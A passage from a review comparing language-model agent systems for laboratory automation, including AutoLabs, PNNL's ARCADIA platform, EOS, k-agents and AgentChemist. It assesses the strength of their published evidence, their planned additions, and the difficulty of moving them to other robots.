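| Fixed rules and conventional AI | 78% | 0.26 | 73% |

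The newer generation of language models did better here too, but only slightly. The tasks took about four minutes, so the results are weak evidence about eight-hour runs. They do suggest that the choice of language model matters less when sensors can correct the robot as it works than it does in AutoLabs, where a wrong amount goes straight into the file.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the robot depends on calibration and a fairly fixed layout, and that it cannot ask what an ambiguous request means. The user's titration request was correspondingly detailed. It specified the starting and final pH, told the robot not to act while the pH was changing, and listed four graphs for the report. AutoLabs would probably also have been more reliable with requests this detailed.

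### ARCADIA and PNNL's wider programme

PNNL plans systems of this kind across its laboratories. Its Center for Robotics and Autonomy trains and lends out specialists, builds shared infrastructure and studies how to make autonomous systems reliable. The centre's director, Bob Runkle, said in PNNL's August release that "autonomy will touch every experiment in five years".

The centre's main platform is ARCADIA, short for Agentic Robotics and Curated AI Data for Intelligent Autonomy. PNNL describes four groups of agents. The first helps form hypotheses and design experiments, the second turns the designs into instructions for robots and instruments, the third adjusts conditions during a run, and the fourth analyses the results to guide the next round. A central data store keeps the results and a record of how the laboratory produced them.

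Much of this description is in the future tense, and PNNL gives no success rates or experimental results for the platform as a whole. Runkle, who is not a programmer, said that ARCADIA already lets users control an experiment in plain language. The demonstration published with the release shows a small machine moving a desk across a room, which is a very different task from running a timed esterification.

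Some connected projects are further along. SciLink, a set of agents that ARCADIA uses, helps with hypotheses, experimental design, simulation and analysis. PNNL and Ginkgo Bioworks have also built a platform that automates experiments on microbes that live without oxygen. According to Tri-Cities Business News (2025), its users can design the experiments themselves, approve changes that an AI proposes, or let the AI work on a problem up to a set point.

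PNNL mentions neither AutoLabs nor Big Kahuna in its description of ARCADIA or in the August release, although AutoLabs seems to fit the platform's second group of agents, which write instructions for robots. The robots PNNL names are an Opentrons and a Tecan Fluent. *Automated Chemical Experiment Design*, PNNL's project page for AutoLabs, lists it under a separate generative AI programme.

AutoLabs may still be connected to ARCADIA later. Malachi Schram, who leads ARCADIA's development, said that much work on AI agents is under way across the laboratory and that the platform should bring together existing and new projects. There is no public evidence yet that AutoLabs is part of ARCADIA, so ARCADIA's progress should not count as evidence about AutoLabs.

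### Planned additions to AutoLabs

In the journal version, Panapitiya and colleagues list several additions they would like to make:

- the laboratory's standard operating procedures, which agents could consult;
- a memory of earlier steps and past experiments;
- searches of the web and of literature chosen by the user;
- automatic revision of the agents' prompts;
- a way for AutoLabs to try different teams of agents and keep the best;
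- support for other laboratory robots.

Panapitiya also told Rock-Torcivia in July that work on memory, literature review and self-improvement was under way. Neither PNNL's August release nor its page on ARCADIA reports that any of these is finished. The closest existing feature is the ability to retrieve past procedures.

A memory could have the same problem as retrieval. If an engineer failed to correct a procedure that lacked a stirring step and AutoLabs stored it, later agents might copy the omission. The team could avoid this by storing only procedures that had run successfully and produced a sensible measurement, but AutoLabs does not yet receive measurements.

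Revising prompts automatically would require new test experiments, because a program that kept rewriting the prompt to raise the scores would fit it even more closely to the five existing experiments. Choosing the best team of agents would also require new experiments, especially since the differences among the top configurations were small.

### Moving to other robots

The PNNL team writes that one could adapt AutoLabs to another robot by changing the system prompt and the output format. This probably understates the work, because the guided checks also contain details of Big Kahuna, such as its plate layouts and the labels for its dispensing devices. The team also had to study files from earlier runs by hand before writing the code that produces the hardware file, and they would have to do something similar for each new machine.

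The experiments may not carry over completely to other robots either. Adding, setting and transferring are general operations, but three of the five experiments include a solid, and many liquid-handling robots cannot dispense powders. With those robots, a person would have to weigh the naphthalene, lithium salts and benzoic acid, or the agents would have to plan for ready-made solutions.

In the EOS tests, the agent wrote mostly correct protocols for two platforms it had not been designed for, after the team described each platform in a structured list of devices and tasks. AutoLabs instead keeps most of its knowledge of the robot in a long prompt, part of which contradicts itself. Moving the robot's limits and commands into a structured list would make it easier to change robots, and ordinary code could use the same list to check the steps.

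Common standards could reduce the work further. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia (2026), in *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*, point to SiLA 2, a shared set of commands for laboratory devices from different makers. They also warn that many instruments still lack good machine-readable descriptions and that different versions of the standards make systems hard to maintain.

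An Opentrons or Tecan robot would be a good first test, because the AutoLabs team names both makers as possible targets and PNNL already uses their machines in ARCADIA. The team could adapt the two experiments that use no solids, the imine synthesis and the timed esterification, and record how many hours the adaptation takes and how the scores compare. Until someone tries this, the only evidence that AutoLabs can work with other robots is its design.

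### How the kinds of evidence compare

The four systems with published tests have quite different strengths:

| System | Scored instructions | Simulation | Physical runs | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoLabs | 1,000 procedures from five requests, scored by step and amount | All five experiments | Two experiments | None reported |
| EOS agent | 65 colour-mixing protocols, judged correct or not, and smaller tests on two platforms | A campaign of 30 colour mixtures | None | A near-perfect colour match, in simulation only |
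| k-agents | 80 instructions | Not part of the main tests | Calibration, a three-hour search and a three-qubit state | Working pulse settings and the quality of the quantum state |
| AgentChemist | Completion of whole tasks | Not part of the main tests | Titrations and weighing | Acid strengths, a calcium concentration and weighing errors |

*Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026) reviews work published up to early September 2026. It lists AutoLabs, CLAIRify and ORGANA among systems that connect software to laboratory equipment. The review distinguishes plausible text and benchmark scores from stronger evidence, such as chemical validation, new experiments and replication by other groups. Most of the evidence for AutoLabs is of the weaker kind, while AgentChemist and k-agents have measurements from new experiments.

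Kumar and colleagues also warn against crediting a language model with what a whole system achieves. When an optimiser picks the experiment and ordinary code controls the hardware, researchers can't credit the language model alone for a good result unless they test the parts separately. AutoLabs provides much stronger evidence on this point, because comparing its 20 configurations shows that the model mattered more than the number of agents and that tools could make amounts less accurate. Angelopoulos and colleagues report no results for their agent without the automatic check, so one can't tell how much the check contributed to the 97%.

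The scores for separate steps, settings and amounts also make faults easier to find. The AutoLabs results show that agents leave out cooling the plate when the user doesn't request it, whereas a report that 4% of titrations failed gives a developer little information about what to fix.

AutoLabs is weakest on feedback. It finishes its work before the robot starts, so it can't detect that a powder has not dissolved or that a vial weighs too little. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia found similar limits in most of the laboratory robots they reviewed, which still follow fixed scripts and have little ability to perceive their surroundings or handle errors. But language-model agents can already use feedback when the equipment supplies it. For example, k-agents repeated a measurement that had too little data, and AgentChemist waited for a steady pH.

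AutoLabs has many scored procedures but few physical runs because, as *ChemWorld* (2026) points out, samples, access to instruments and the time each experiment takes limit how often a physical laboratory can repeat exactly the same test. The PNNL team generated 200 procedures for the imine synthesis alone, and running the eight-hour heating step for each, one after another, would take 67 days.

The team could instead run a small sample of procedures with a range of scores. For example, it could choose ten for the imine synthesis, have an engineer remove any that are unsafe, and measure how much product each remaining one makes. If procedures with higher F1 scores and lower nRMSEs produced results closer to those of the reference procedure, the 1,000 scored procedures would become much stronger evidence. Otherwise, the scoring would need to change before anyone used it to choose between models.
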